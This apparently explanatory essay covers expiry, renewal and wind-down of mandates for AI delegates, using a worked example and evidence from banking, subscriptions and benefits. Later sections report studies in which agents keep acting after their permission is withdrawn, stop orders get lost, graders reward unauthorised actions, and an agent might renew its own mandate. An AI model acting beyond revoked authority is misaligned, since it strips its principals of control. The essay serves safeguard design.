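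The trial that Cyber Daily suggests, with three agents on thirty-day leases, would be too small to measure any of this. Running it for a year would produce 36 renewals, but at the same rate of one mandate in ten going stale each year, a company should expect only 0.3 stale mandates among them. The trial could show how badly the company set up its agents. The article recommends counting the permissions removed at renewal, the integrations nobody needs, the agents without a clear owner, and the agents that people repeatedly have to rescue. The company would probably find many of those faults at the first renewal. It would also learn how long a proper review takes, which it needs to know before it can choose a sensible term.

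## Limiting lapses that nobody intended

The model for choosing a term assumed that Ruth would forget one renewal in five. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate for AI delegates, but bank customers, subscribers, online voters and benefit claimants have all faced renewal deadlines, sometimes in their millions. Their lapse rates combine accidental lapses with those of people who were glad to let the arrangement end, so the two need to be separated before the rates are useful.

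### The 90-day deadline in open banking

Under EU rules that took full effect in September 2019, and that Britain kept when it left, a bank had to apply "strong customer authentication" whenever a customer, or an app she had authorised, looked at her account online. This required her to prove her identity in two different ways, such as a password and a fingerprint. An exemption let the bank skip the check if she had passed it within the past 90 days. Once the 90 days had passed, the app lost access until she passed the check again with the bank.

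The deadline was partly a security measure and partly a form of renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, said in guidance that the deadline should "prompt customers to reassess whether they still wish to consent". The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which wrote the technical standards for British banks, quotes this guidance in *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*.

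Many customers did not come back in time. One firm told OBIE that it lost about 13 per cent of its active customers every 90 days. Duncan (2021) reports in *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry* that a trade association gave the FCA a range of 20 to 40 per cent. The Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), which lobbies for such firms, collected rates from 13 to 65 per cent, depending on the business. If none of the lost customers return, a firm that loses 13 per cent of its customers at each of four deadlines a year has 57 per cent left at the end of the year, and one that loses 30 per cent has 24 per cent.

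Some of those customers had presumably lost interest in the app. Ghela Boskovich, the head of FDATA Europe, gives figures for one firm in The Paypers that allow a rough split:

| What the firm's customers did | Share of all customers |
|---|---|
| Reauthenticated at day 90 | About 27 per cent |
| Reconnected after day 90 | About 40 per cent |
| Did not reauthenticate, but logged in to the app later | More than 16 per cent |
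| Did not reauthenticate or log in again | Less than 17 per cent |

The middle two rows look like accidental lapses, and together they cover more than half of the firm's customers. The last row includes everyone who might have wanted to leave, but probably also some people who tried to renew and gave up. The split is not exact, since some customers who logged in after the deadline may have done so to close their accounts. If it is roughly right, the deadline interrupted at least three customers who wanted the service for every one who did not.

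All these figures came from companies that lost revenue at the deadline, or from their lobbyists. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) put no value on the benefits of changing the rule, because the regulator knew of no data that could predict how many more customers would stay. The industry's complaint is still believable, because renewing was a nuisance. Banks could ignore the exemption, and some demanded the check more often than every 90 days or even at every visit, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). A customer with accounts at four banks might have to renew on four different days. The first version of the British standards had no renewal function, so customers had to set up a new connection each time. OBIE estimated that about 2.3 million of the 4.2 million connections authorised under that version came from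 returning customers.

An interruption could also be expensive. In one of OBIE's examples, a business that has given its accountant lasting access to its bank accounts misses the 90-day check and pays a penalty because the accountant cannot file its tax return on time. In another, an app that moves money between accounts to prevent overdrafts stops working without the customer noticing. Steward's work is closer to these services than to a budgeting chart.

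The FCA changed the British rule in November 2021, saying that the old process made customers more likely to drop out, according to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*. Since March 2022, an exemption has let banks apply the strong check just once, when a customer first connects the app. The app's provider must then ask her every 90 days whether she still consents. She reconfirms in an app she already has open instead of at each of her banks. The exemption is optional for banks, according to Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS*, but the FCA strongly encouraged them to use it.

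Only three of the 90 responses that the FCA counted opposed dropping the bank check. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on consumers' behalf, accepted that 90 days was too short for many people but wanted to keep the check at intervals of six months or a year. It argued that a compulsory check protects inactive customers, because a provider loses access to their data if they do nothing. It also wanted banks to remind customers every 90 days who was reading their accounts.

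The panel's concern was reasonable, because the new rule leaves the question to the company that loses most if the customer says no. The EU kept the bank involved. Some of the more than 1,200 responses to its consultation favoured 90 days, citing fraud, while others favoured a year or more, citing low risk, and others wanted no renewal at all. The EBA settled on 180 days, required banks to use the exemption when an app is reading the account, and let them demand the check at any time if they had objective reasons to suspect fraud.

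For Ruth, the British version would be enough to let Steward keep reading the rent account, but it would be too weak for trading, because an agent that controls her app could tap "yes" for her and the bank would no longer check. British rules may change again. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) says ministers will begin revoking the detailed authentication regulations so that the FCA can write outcome-based rules. The government also expects AI agents to start making payments for consumers.

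### What happens when a subscriber's card is replaced

Most subscriptions renew automatically, so they normally show nothing about how people respond to deadlines. The exception is the month when a customer's bank card is replaced. The old card number or expiry date stops working, and the customer has to enter the new one or lose the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these replacements to study what people do when they have to choose. They used records from a large American card network to follow subscribers to ten popular services whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up.

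About 2 per cent of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 per cent in each of two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol with the same accounts recovered fully, so most of these people had not moved their spending to another card.

The three economists built a model to turn that jump into a measure of attention. Let *v* be what the service is worth to a customer in a given month, minus its price. It starts above zero, or she would not have signed up, and then drifts:

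*v*ₜ = *ρv*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ,

where *ρ* determines how much of last month's value carries over and *ε* is a random shock. Each month she thinks about the subscription with probability *λ*. If she does, she cancels when *v* has fallen below zero. If she doesn't, she pays for another month whatever *v* is. In the month after a card replacement, the model sets *λ* to 1. A service whose customers leave steadily, with only a small jump at replacement, must have attentive customers. One that loses hardly anybody until the card changes, and then loses a third of them, must have customers who were not looking.

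The average estimate of *λ* was 0.18 a month. At that rate, a customer thinks about her subscription about once every five and a half months, and about 30 per cent of customers go six months without thinking about it. Estimates ranged from 0.50 for the most closely watched service to 0.045, or about once every 22 months, for the least.

Customers' inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87 per cent, compared with what they would earn if customers decided every month whether to renew. According to the model, a forced choice every six months would remove 45 per cent of that excess. If attentive customers would have paid a service $100, inattentive ones pay it about $187, and a compulsory choice twice a year would reduce this to about $148. A second model, in which customers are attentive but find cancelling a bother, gives nearly the same answer, 48 per cent. The card data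 fit both models, though the economists suspect that inattention matters more.

Both estimates hold prices and the people who sign up fixed. Einav and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates the effect. They cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people subscribed when the offer renewed automatically, evidently because some readers knew they would forget to cancel.

The jump in cancellations can include customers who never saw the email about their failed payment, as well as those who wanted to leave. The inattention model treats both groups as wanting to leave, because it assumes that everybody whose card changes makes a deliberate choice. The second model allows for people who would have liked to stay but found the new card details too much trouble. According to one footnote, about 20 per cent of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within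 the 25 months of the study, which hints at how many left by mistake or changed their minds. That figure covers all cancellations, including those of people who drop a streaming service every summer, so it can't be a clean rate of accidental lapse. It does suggest that most subscription lapses are wanted, whereas most in Boskovich's figures look accidental.

The difference makes sense because leaving a subscription you don't value saves money every month, while the open banking customers often had a free or useful app and a tedious task to complete at the bank. An AI delegate could resemble either case. An expiry date saves Ruth the subscription fee and the risk if she has stopped caring about Steward, but she loses out if Steward collects her rents and she forgets to renew.

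Einav and colleagues suggest that a rule might require active renewal only for inactive accounts. That would work for film subscriptions, where activity means somebody is watching, but not for an AI agent, which keeps its account active whether or not its principal is alive. A supplier that wants to postpone renewal because an account is active should count only what the principal does herself.

### Votes that fade

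The Internet Computer, the online network that reduces inactive members' voting power, has tried periodic confirmation on a large scale. Members lock up the network's tokens in accounts called neurons and get votes in proportion. Most never study a proposal, and instead set their neuron to follow another one and collect the rewards for voting. Many follow DFINITY, the foundation that built the network.

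Since early 2025, each holder has had to act every six months by voting directly, choosing whom to follow, or pressing a button to confirm her current choice. If she does none of these, her voting power falls to the minimum over the seventh month, and the system then deletes her list of neurons to follow. The network's app warns her a month before the decline starts.

A critic who posts as Accumulating.icp calculated in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, a 2025 forum thread, that the first deadline had removed about 107.7 million units of voting power by late March. That was about 22 per cent of the total and left 389.5 million. The critic later put the loss at 175 million, but this matches an earlier projection in the thread, not a count, and the projection was based on the usual turnout in governance votes.

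DFINITY argued for repeating the exercise, instead of resetting everybody once, because holders die or lose their keys. In *Periodic confirmation*, the thread that settled the design, one participant asked how else anyone could stop a dead holder's neuron from following others and perhaps deciding a critical vote. Another participant in the later thread pointed out that such votes only accumulate, since nobody can use a lost key to leave.

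The objection is that when some votes lapse, the remaining ones count for more. DFINITY's share of the vote rose from 20.03 to 25.53 per cent without it buying any tokens. An attacker would also need fewer tokens for a majority. DFINITY replied that the lapsed tokens stay locked, so an attacker would have to buy enough others on the open market, which it thought would be prohibitively expensive. It also expected its own influence to fall, because the votes of inactive members who had followed it would no longer count.

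The critic's figures support the direction of that last claim, at least for motions, which set general policy. DFINITY's share of the vote on motions, including its followers, rose from 34.1 to 42 per cent. Its bloc shrank from about 170 million to about 164 million, but the total shrank much faster. A DFINITY representative noted in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* that an earlier reset had already cut inactive followers out of governance votes, so the result might differ for technical upgrades, on which far more members followed DFINITY by default.

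Nobody knows how many of the lapsed holders were dead, locked out, uninterested or just late. The design still works fairly well, because an unintended lapse is easy to undo. A holder who returns gets her voting power back at once by voting or pressing the button, as a reply in the *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* thread explains. If she stays away until the system deletes her choices, she has to make them again, which is a little more work. A dead holder's votes stay out of the count. Pressing the button doesn't show that a holder thought about her choice, and one press can confirm all her neurons.

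In the earlier design thread, *Periodic confirmation*, some members wanted the rewards forfeited by inactive holders to go to active ones. DFINITY rightly refused to change the formula at that stage, observing that active members would then have a financial reason not to remind the others. AI delegation carries the same risk. If Fernhill charged Ruth a fee to restart Steward, it would earn more by letting her forget to reconfirm.

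MakerDAO, which runs a lending system on a blockchain, attached the expiry date to the delegate instead. Holders of its MKR token could give their votes to a delegate through a contract. The older version of this contract expired on a fixed date, after which holders had to delegate again if they still wanted to. The newer version shows no expiry date. MakerDAO's *Aligned Delegates*, from early April 2025, lists 14 old contracts holding about 62 MKR in total and 15 new ones holding about 192,000.

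As a result, nearly all the delegated votes in the listing now continue until someone withdraws them. Holders may have moved because they disliked expiry, but they may also have had other reasons or simply followed their delegates. An expiry date on the delegate's contract also ends every holder's delegation on the same day, whether the holder is attentive or dead, so even attentive holders have to delegate again. The Internet Computer instead gives each holder a separate timer, which restarts whenever that holder does something.

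### When the person renewing needs the benefit

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the harm caused by accidental lapses in an essential service. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. Congress stopped them from removing most people during the pandemic, and the checks resumed in spring 2023 for more than 90 million members.

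By September 2024, more than 25 million people had lost their Medicaid cover, according to the health research organisation KFF. In 69 per cent of cases the reason was procedural. The state had sent a form to an old address, received no answer or not received every document, but had not found the person ineligible. Not all of these lapses were necessarily accidental, since someone with a new job and an employer's insurance has little reason to fill in the form.

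The federal health department forecast in 2022 that about 15 million people would leave Medicaid and that 6.8 million of them would still be eligible. In early 2024, KFF surveyed adults who had lost Medicaid and found that 47 per cent already had it again, while 23 per cent had no insurance. Most of those who returned had presumably been eligible all along and had gone without cover for a while because of paperwork.

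Some lapses were the states' own fault. States are supposed to try first to renew each person's cover using data they already hold, such as wage records, without sending a form. In 2023 federal officials discovered that systems in about 30 states were assessing whole households together, so a child could lose cover because a parent earned too much or had not replied. States had to restore cover to nearly half a million people.

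The cleanest evidence comes from food assistance, which families also have to renew, usually with an interview. In *Program Recertification Costs* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville studied a Californian programme that assigned interview dates more or less at random. Families with an interview late in their final month were more likely to lose benefits than families with an early one, because they had less time to reschedule or to find a missing document. Given the random assignment, the two groups must have been about equally eligible, so the extra losses were accidental.

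Automatic renewal from existing data would solve much of Medicaid's problem, but it can't solve a mandate's, because records can show a person's income but not whether Ruth still wants Steward. A record such as a death certificate can safely trigger an early end to a mandate, but records can't safely trigger a renewal.

The benefit figures are also a reason to avoid short terms for essential powers. A 2025 law makes states check the eligibility of most adults in Medicaid's expansion group every six months instead of every year, starting with renewals due at the end of December 2026. Unless the states' systems improve, doubling the deadlines will cause many more lapses among people who still qualify. For the same reason, it made sense for Ruth's sample mandate to let Steward pay the insurance for a year but trade for only three months.

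### Notice, grace periods and a second contact

Ruth's mandate already provides for reminders 30 days and 7 days before each end date. Thirty days is about the least that would work, given what happened to the Californian families whose interview came late. The reminder should name the powers that will end and what will stop as a result ("Steward will no longer hire repair firms"), since a vague notice about updating her preferences is easy to ignore. It should come by more than one route, because people have lost their health insurance over an old address. It should also tell her to open the app herself instead of giving her a link. The Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted banks to send their reminders in a way that kept the risk of fraud low, and a fraudster could use a fake reminder about Steward to get approval from someone who controls three warehouses.

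Fernhill has a strong incentive to send these reminders, because under expiry it loses any customer who forgets to renew. Under automatic renewal, a supplier earns most from customers who never think about the arrangement. The risk under expiry is that the reminders will be too persuasive, so each one should include a button for ending the agent's authority that is as large as the button for keeping it.

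Steward's power to trade should stop at the deadline, and the grace period should only give Ruth time to restart it without setting everything up again. If Steward could go on trading for 30 days after the deadline, Ruth would in effect have a four-month term, and a delegate whose principal had died would get an extra month. During the grace period, Fernhill keeps her limits, her instructions and the list of approved tenants, and Steward resumes as soon as she has completed the review she missed. She should not be able to skip the review, or renewing late would become easier than renewing on time. The new term should also run from the old end date, so that someone who always renews three weeks late doesn't gradually lengthen her terms.

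How would this work for the powers that end on 9 April?

| Date | What Fernhill does | If Ruth has forgotten | If Ruth died in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Writes to Ruth, Miriam and Daniel | She may renew now | Miriam or Daniel may report the death, if it has happened by then |
| 2 April | Writes again, telephones Ruth, and asks Miriam to check on her if she does not answer | Miriam reminds her | Miriam reports the death, and the whole mandate ends |
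| 9 April, midnight | Stops trading, hiring and new leases, and tells all three that it has done so | She notices when a repair is not booked, if not before | Steward loses these powers even if nobody has told Fernhill, but it goes on paying bills and keeping the books until someone reports the death or the mandate ends in January |
| 10 April to 9 May | Keeps her settings | She completes the review and the powers return the same day | Daniel can ask for records, but has no right to renew until a court confirms him |
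| After 9 May | Deletes the lapsed permissions | She must grant the powers afresh | The powers cannot return under the old mandate |

Every safeguard in this table except the second contact, Miriam, depends on Ruth reading her messages, so the others will fail if Ruth is dead or in hospital. An unanswered renewal request is a reason for somebody to go and see her. The second contact should be a person who would notice if Ruth were ill, and ideally one who doesn't inherit from her. Miriam doesn't need to see any accounts. She only needs to know that a deadline is near and that Ruth hasn't replied.

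Miriam should not be able to renew the mandate just because Ruth is slow to respond, since that would give Miriam control of Ruth's property whenever Ruth went on holiday. But suppose Ruth is in hospital for three weeks in January, when the whole mandate is about to end, and no doctor has yet said that she can't manage her affairs. The mandate could let Miriam extend the power to pay bills once, for 30 days, with the same spending limits. She could not extend the powers to trade or handle leases, so a mistake by her would at worst lead to a month of unwanted insurance and electricity.

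DFINITY rejected a single reset partly because so much voting power might vanish on one day that the network could not approve an urgent repair. A firm that starts forty delegates in the same week and gives each a one-year term runs a similar risk, because all the terms will end together. Spreading the end dates over the year avoids this at no extra cost and gives staff time to review each delegate properly. Ruth, by contrast, may face separate deadlines from her bank, her broker and Fernhill. She should be able to make one decision that all three accept, much as one of OBIE's proposals would let a customer refresh her access to several banks with a single check.

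Nobody has tried any of these safeguards on mandates like Ruth's, so the size of the benefit is a guess. If they cut her chance of a lapse from 20 to 5 per cent and the cost of each lapse from $500 to $100, the best term in the earlier model would fall from 6.6 months to about four.

Suppliers could replace the guess with data by tracking what happens to each renewal. OBIE wanted firms to record completed renewals, overdue ones, and those that customers cancelled when reminded. Most of the figures from open banking combined the last two, which makes them hard to interpret. Fernhill should also record how many people restore a lapsed power, and how soon. If most of them return within a week, the notices are failing. If a customer neither cancels nor returns, and her second contact can't reach her either, Fernhill should leave the power off.

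## Stopping the agent safely when its mandate ends

Under Ruth's mandate, Steward's powers to trade, hire and sign end at midnight on 9 April. After that, a computer has to check the expiry time against a clock and refuse any request from Steward. Computer scientists worked out a reliable way to do this in the 1980s, while trying to keep copies of files up to date.

### Rights that lapse by themselves

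When *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) was published, workstations kept copies of files from a central server because asking the server at every use was slow. A copy became outdated when somebody changed the original. *Leases* proposed that the server attach a lease to each copy, giving the workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". While the lease runs, the server changes the file only with the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed and can't approve, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change without needing to reach the workstation.

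The Andrew file system in effect granted leases that never expired and notified workstations when a file changed. If the notice got lost, a workstation could keep using an outdated copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Revoking an agent's authority has the same weakness, because it depends on a message getting through.

Shorter leases need more messages. If a workstation reads files *R* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, the read that obtains the lease covers about *Rt* further reads, so the workstation checks with the server on only one read in every 1 + *Rt*. Gray and Cheriton measured *R* at 0.864, so with a 10-second lease the workstation checked only about a tenth of its reads. Endless leases would have removed those checks too. But even when every read was checked, checking made up only 30 per cent of the server's traffic, so for files that nobody shared,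 the total load with 10-second leases was just 4.5 per cent higher than with endless ones.

The holder has to stop using its lease slightly before the lease expires on the server, to allow for the time the lease took to arrive and any difference between the two clocks. Otherwise, if the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder may keep using a right that has expired on the server. The opposite errors only cause early renewals. Steward should therefore stop trading a few minutes before midnight, and the broker should refuse its orders from midnight by the broker's own clock.

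Renewing a lease shows only that its holder is still running. Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that an idle workstation could keep renewing leases on files that nobody was using. Steward would likewise keep renewing its lease on time after Ruth's death, so a person has to be involved at some level above the lease.

### One renewal by a person, hundreds by machines

A mandate can work in two layers. Ruth renews the mandate itself, with its powers and end date. Under that mandate, the bank and the broker issue Steward short-lived credentials, each time checking first that the mandate is still in force. Ruth never sees these credential renewals, so they don't cause the approval fatigue that Surapani and colleagues also warn about.

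If a mandate lasts 30 days and its credentials last an hour, Ruth renews the mandate once a month, while the machines renew the credentials about 720 times (30 × 24).

If nobody issues Steward a new credential after its mandate ends, its last credential expires within one credential lifetime, which here is an hour. A service whose clock is slow might accept it for longer, so Steward could overrun by up to an hour plus the largest clock error. When the end date is known in advance, the bank can reduce the overrun to the clock error alone by never setting a credential to expire after the mandate ends.

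The time of day still matters if the mandate ends without warning. Suppose Miriam reports Ruth's death at noon on 2 April. Under the sample mandate, each of Steward's credentials lasts a day. If the broker had issued one at 11 a.m. that day, Steward could trade until 11 a.m. on 3 April unless the broker also acted on the report.

| Credential lifetime | Automatic renewals in 30 days | Longest overrun after an unexpected end, plus clock error |
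|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 720 | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 30 | 1 day |
| 30 days | 1 | 30 days |

A one-hour credential looks better than a one-day credential for trading, since 720 automatic renewals are almost no work for the broker. But very short credentials make agents vulnerable to outages. If the broker's issuing system is down for ten minutes, every agent with a one-minute credential stops, perhaps halfway through a task. Steward could renew each hourly credential after 30 minutes, which would double the number of renewals but let it keep working through an outage of up to half an hour.

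### The example of web certificates

A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real holder of a web address. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate issuers set the rules for certificates, voted to shorten their maximum lifetime in stages. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. It falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029.

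An administrator can renew a 398-day certificate by hand about once a year. With 47-day certificates, each site needs about eight renewals a year, and someone with fifty sites has to make nearly 400. Almost everyone will therefore leave the job to software, as supporters of the change wanted.

Even companies with plenty of engineers forget to renew certificates. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for about 32 million people in Britain who relied on O2's network. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams failed for about three hours after Microsoft let a certificate expire.

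Automation works for certificates because software can check who controls a web address, but it can't check whether Ruth still wants Steward to act for her. The 30-day mandate in the worked example would need twelve renewals a year, more than the 47-day limit requires of a website. Ruth would be tempted to automate them using the software most readily available to her, which is Steward, so the agent could end up renewing its own mandate. It makes more sense for the credentials to last an hour and the mandate to last several months before Ruth has to renew it.

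### When a stop order gets lost

Research on agents has focused on granting authority. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 dealt with authority and that almost none offered a way to withdraw a permission while an agent is running or to let it expire. Several studies published since July 2026 have begun to address this, mostly by showing how an agent can still act after someone has stopped it.

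Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, the checkpoints through which an agent reaches tools such as a database. They sent each revocation to two relay servers, each responsible for four gateways. When both relays worked, no call got through. In the faulty runs, one relay confirmed and stored the revocation but could not pass it on to its gateways. In each of 30 runs on two separate installations, those gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 calls and let them all through.

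The proportion depends on how Liu and colleagues divided the calls between gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. More worryingly, the sender saw the same confirmation whether or not the revocation order had worked. When the researchers tested the fault on a live agent, the agent made 145 changes to files and databases after the revocation. An end date inside the credential would limit this kind of failure, because each gateway would already have the date and need no further message.

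*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all of them, some action could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. In many cases, this depended on technical details that the user would never see, such as whether a tool ran in a separate thread. Khan concludes that the check on whether an action is still allowed has to happen outside the agent's software. For Steward, the bank and the broker would have to do this check.

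### What is already under way

On 8 April, Steward places an order to sell some shares if their price reaches $50, and the broker accepts it. Steward's power to trade ends the next night, but the order stays in the broker's queue. Steward's credential isn't checked again, so the shares may be sold a week later.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how a job that another computer has already accepted can still go ahead after an agent's controller cancels the task, revokes the access token and confirms that the program has exited. They tested this with 17 prepared cases on a single machine. In both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, the late action took effect after the agent's side had acknowledged the cancellation. It also took effect when the controller blocked new grants of authority but changed nothing at the receiving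 service. When the receiving service blocked the old authority as well, it rejected the action in both cases. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a second process was working from outdated information.

That small test with simulated services isolates the cause but does not show how real banks or brokers behave. Zhu and Wang are usefully strict about evidence, however. Their system reports that an authority has ended only if every registered service has accounted for its outstanding work. If a service can't respond, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. An expiry date counts as evidence only with a trustworthy clock, a stated limit on the clock's error, and proof that the date also covers work derived from the original authority. The procedure does not reverse actions that have already happened.

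Real systems have similar gaps. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined six paths through GitHub, Kubernetes, NATS and Kafka, which companies use to manage code, run programs and pass messages. In Kafka, every server in the test had applied a revocation, yet a request that had passed its check earlier could still write data. NATS could report no waiting messages while work it had already handed out could still publish a result. Santos-Grueiro chose the six paths for their variety, so the results are little guide to how common the problem is. The repair for Kafka blocked new uses of the revoked authority, then waited for earlier requests to finish before reporting success, without delaying unrelated requests.

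Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may carry out an operation twice if it retries without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. If Steward pays a plumber just before midnight and loses the connection before the bank confirms, somebody has to check the account before paying again.

### Other agents, saved permissions and shared data

Steward may use another agent to book repairs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which sets out a legal design for agents' authority, proposes that revoking one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. That is a sensible default for agents that work only for Ruth. But if the booking agent also works for the owner of the warehouse next door, cutting it off completely would cancel that owner's repairs too.

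*VERA* (2026) offers a more exact rule. When a delegation ends, an agent must stop if the remaining delegations no longer give it a valid path back to someone with authority. Other agents may continue. The booking agent still has a valid path because of the neighbour, so it may continue, but it must drop Ruth's jobs. Zhu and Wang would let a shared job continue only if the agent expressly moved it to an authority that remained valid and sufficient by itself.

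Someone must also be able to enforce the rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, points out that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work alongside those of others. Fernhill can't switch off a booking agent that a roofing company runs, but it can ask the company to stop it, and Ruth's bank can refuse the payments.

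Saved permissions can also survive the end of a mandate. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial or public use and confirmed on three agent systems that a permission could remain usable after the circumstances that justified it had changed. Matching permissions more closely to the original request reduced the problem but didn't remove it. This is another reason Ruth's "always allow" rules should end with the term.

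Ending an agent's mandate does not retrieve information it has already shared. If Steward sent the tenants' payment histories to a letting agency in February, the agency still has them. Steward's judgments may affect decisions for even longer. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired AI systems continue to influence people's decisions, and proposes a decommissioning protocol to trace that influence, though nobody has yet validated the protocol's indicators. Daniel might refuse to renew a tenant's lease because a file marks her as unreliable, without knowing that Steward made that assessment or what it was based on. The records should show which judgments came from the agent.

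### Does it help to tell the agent?

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how agents behave when their authority changes mid-task. Five AI models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while it was still approved and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions.

Agents that received no signal made an unauthorised change in 69 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on the model. With a plain notice, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made one in 95 runs between them. Those figures exclude runs in which Fable's provider refused to answer. Two smaller models did worse. Qwen made 15 unauthorised changes in 36 runs even with notices, mostly because it had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

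A status page that agents could check was less reliable than a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always checked the page, and its unauthorised changes fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked it in 12 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised changes fell from 30 to 22. Fernhill should therefore send Steward a notice as soon as any power ends, rather than rely on it to look up the dates.

But a notice can't replace a check by the service that carries out the action. In a coding test, Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew three models' permission to publish to a live system. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 of their publications, while one that also checked the permission at the moment of publication accepted none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the permission check, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test system for which it had separate permission. This is encouraging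 for wind-downs because it suggests that a capable agent will often take a permitted alternative if its instructions name one.

In another part of the study, the usual scoring program gave full marks on three customer-service tasks to agents that had acted after losing their permission, because it checked only the final state of the database. Suppliers could make the same mistake. If Fernhill judged Steward by completed jobs, it would not notice a delegate working without authority.

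### A wind-down procedure

Guidance on retiring agents is still fairly limited. *Agent Decommissioning*, a practitioner's checklist, calls for an agent to be transferred or retired when its owner leaves, and reviewed after 90 days of inactivity. Steward would never be inactive that long. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing the agent. If someone only revokes an agent's access, the agent may stay registered with other services that still trust it.

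A wind-down for Steward could go as follows:

1. Throughout the term, Fernhill keeps a list of Steward's open orders, bookings, scheduled payments and helper agents, with the permissions each one uses. Steward can't edit the list.
2. A week before a known end date, Steward receives notice and stops starting jobs that it cannot finish in time.
3. At the end, the bank and the broker issue no more ordinary credentials and refuse the old ones. Fernhill disables every timer and trigger that could restart the work.
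4. The broker cancels unfilled orders. The other services report each remaining job as finished, cancelled or unknown, and Fernhill pursues the unknown ones.
5. Steward receives new credentials that cover only the wind-down.
6. Fernhill hands over the assets and records, and obtains a receipt.
7. Fernhill deletes Steward's account, its scheduled jobs and its entries on other companies' access lists.

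The list comes first because the later steps depend on knowing what Steward started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers agent testing, warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity, and that incomplete records may force the operator to interrupt unrelated work. Removing scheduled jobs and entry points also matches a setting in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) that requires an agent to leave the user's systems when its task ends and allows it to return only if the user invokes or installs it again.

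The agent needs separate credentials for the wind-down because its ordinary ones carry powers that have ended. The permitted acts should be routine. Steward may pay a bill of the usual size, cancel an order, reply to a tenant with the name of a person to contact, and report a leak. It may not sign a new lease, even if the old one expires during the wind-down, or sell shares, even if the market is falling.

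Ruth's sample mandate lets Steward pay insurance and utilities for 30 days after the whole mandate ends. It has a gap, since a roofer who is halfway through a job on the last day will finish it and send a bill that Steward can't pay. The wind-down could allow payment of a price already agreed, with no extras. (Whether the roofer has a right to the money is a question about Ruth's obligations, whatever Steward may do.)

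The 30-day wind-down is a bigger problem if Ruth has died. The bank will probably freeze the account before a court confirms Daniel as executor, and under the Restatement a clause allowing payments after notice of her death may have no legal force. A longer wind-down wouldn't solve either problem. It would be safer for Ruth to pay the insurance a year in advance and have the insurer warn Daniel before any cancellation, so that the cover doesn't depend on Steward.

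Most of Ruth's assets need no handover because they are in her own accounts. Fernhill should return any prepaid balance to Ruth or, after her death, to her estate. If an agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet and sealed hardware holds the only copy of the key, deleting the agent would destroy access to any money left in the wallet. The agent has to transfer the money, and a person has to confirm that it arrived, before the agent is deleted.

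Daniel can't collect the full records until the court confirms him. Before then, Fernhill can tell him what he needs to know to protect the buildings, such as when the insurance ends or whether a boiler has failed, and withhold the tenants' bank details. It should also keep an unaltered log for as long as anyone could bring a claim over what Steward did. Zhu and Wang describe a technical note by Moon Lee that sorts the evidence for closing down an agent into authority, execution, commitments and operational state. Those headings would suit Fernhill's final report, since Daniel wouldn't learn about the roofer from a report on Steward's logins alone.

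### When stopping is dangerous

For some agents, 30 days of bill-paying would not be enough. Suppose an agent orders insulin for an elderly man named Victor, arranges his carers' visits and calls a nurse when his blood sugar is too low. His daughter, who renews the mandate, is in hospital on the day it ends. If the agent stops at midnight, Victor could die before anyone notices that the mandate has lapsed.

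An end date is worthless if the agent can carry on whenever it judges that stopping would be dangerous. When full termination would cause serious loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing the agent's powers instead, under remedies and notice periods that the parties agreed beforehand. Victor's agent could still repeat the existing prescription, keep the existing visits and call for help, but it would lose the power to change his dose, dismiss a carer or move money between his accounts.

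Even these functions need someone to take them over. The mandate should name a care agency or clinic that has agreed in advance to do this, and the agent should start the handover at least a week before the end date. The agent should treat the handover as complete only when a person at the agency confirms that they have the medication list and house keys. A message in the agency's inbox is not enough proof, just as stored revocation orders were not in the gateway experiment.

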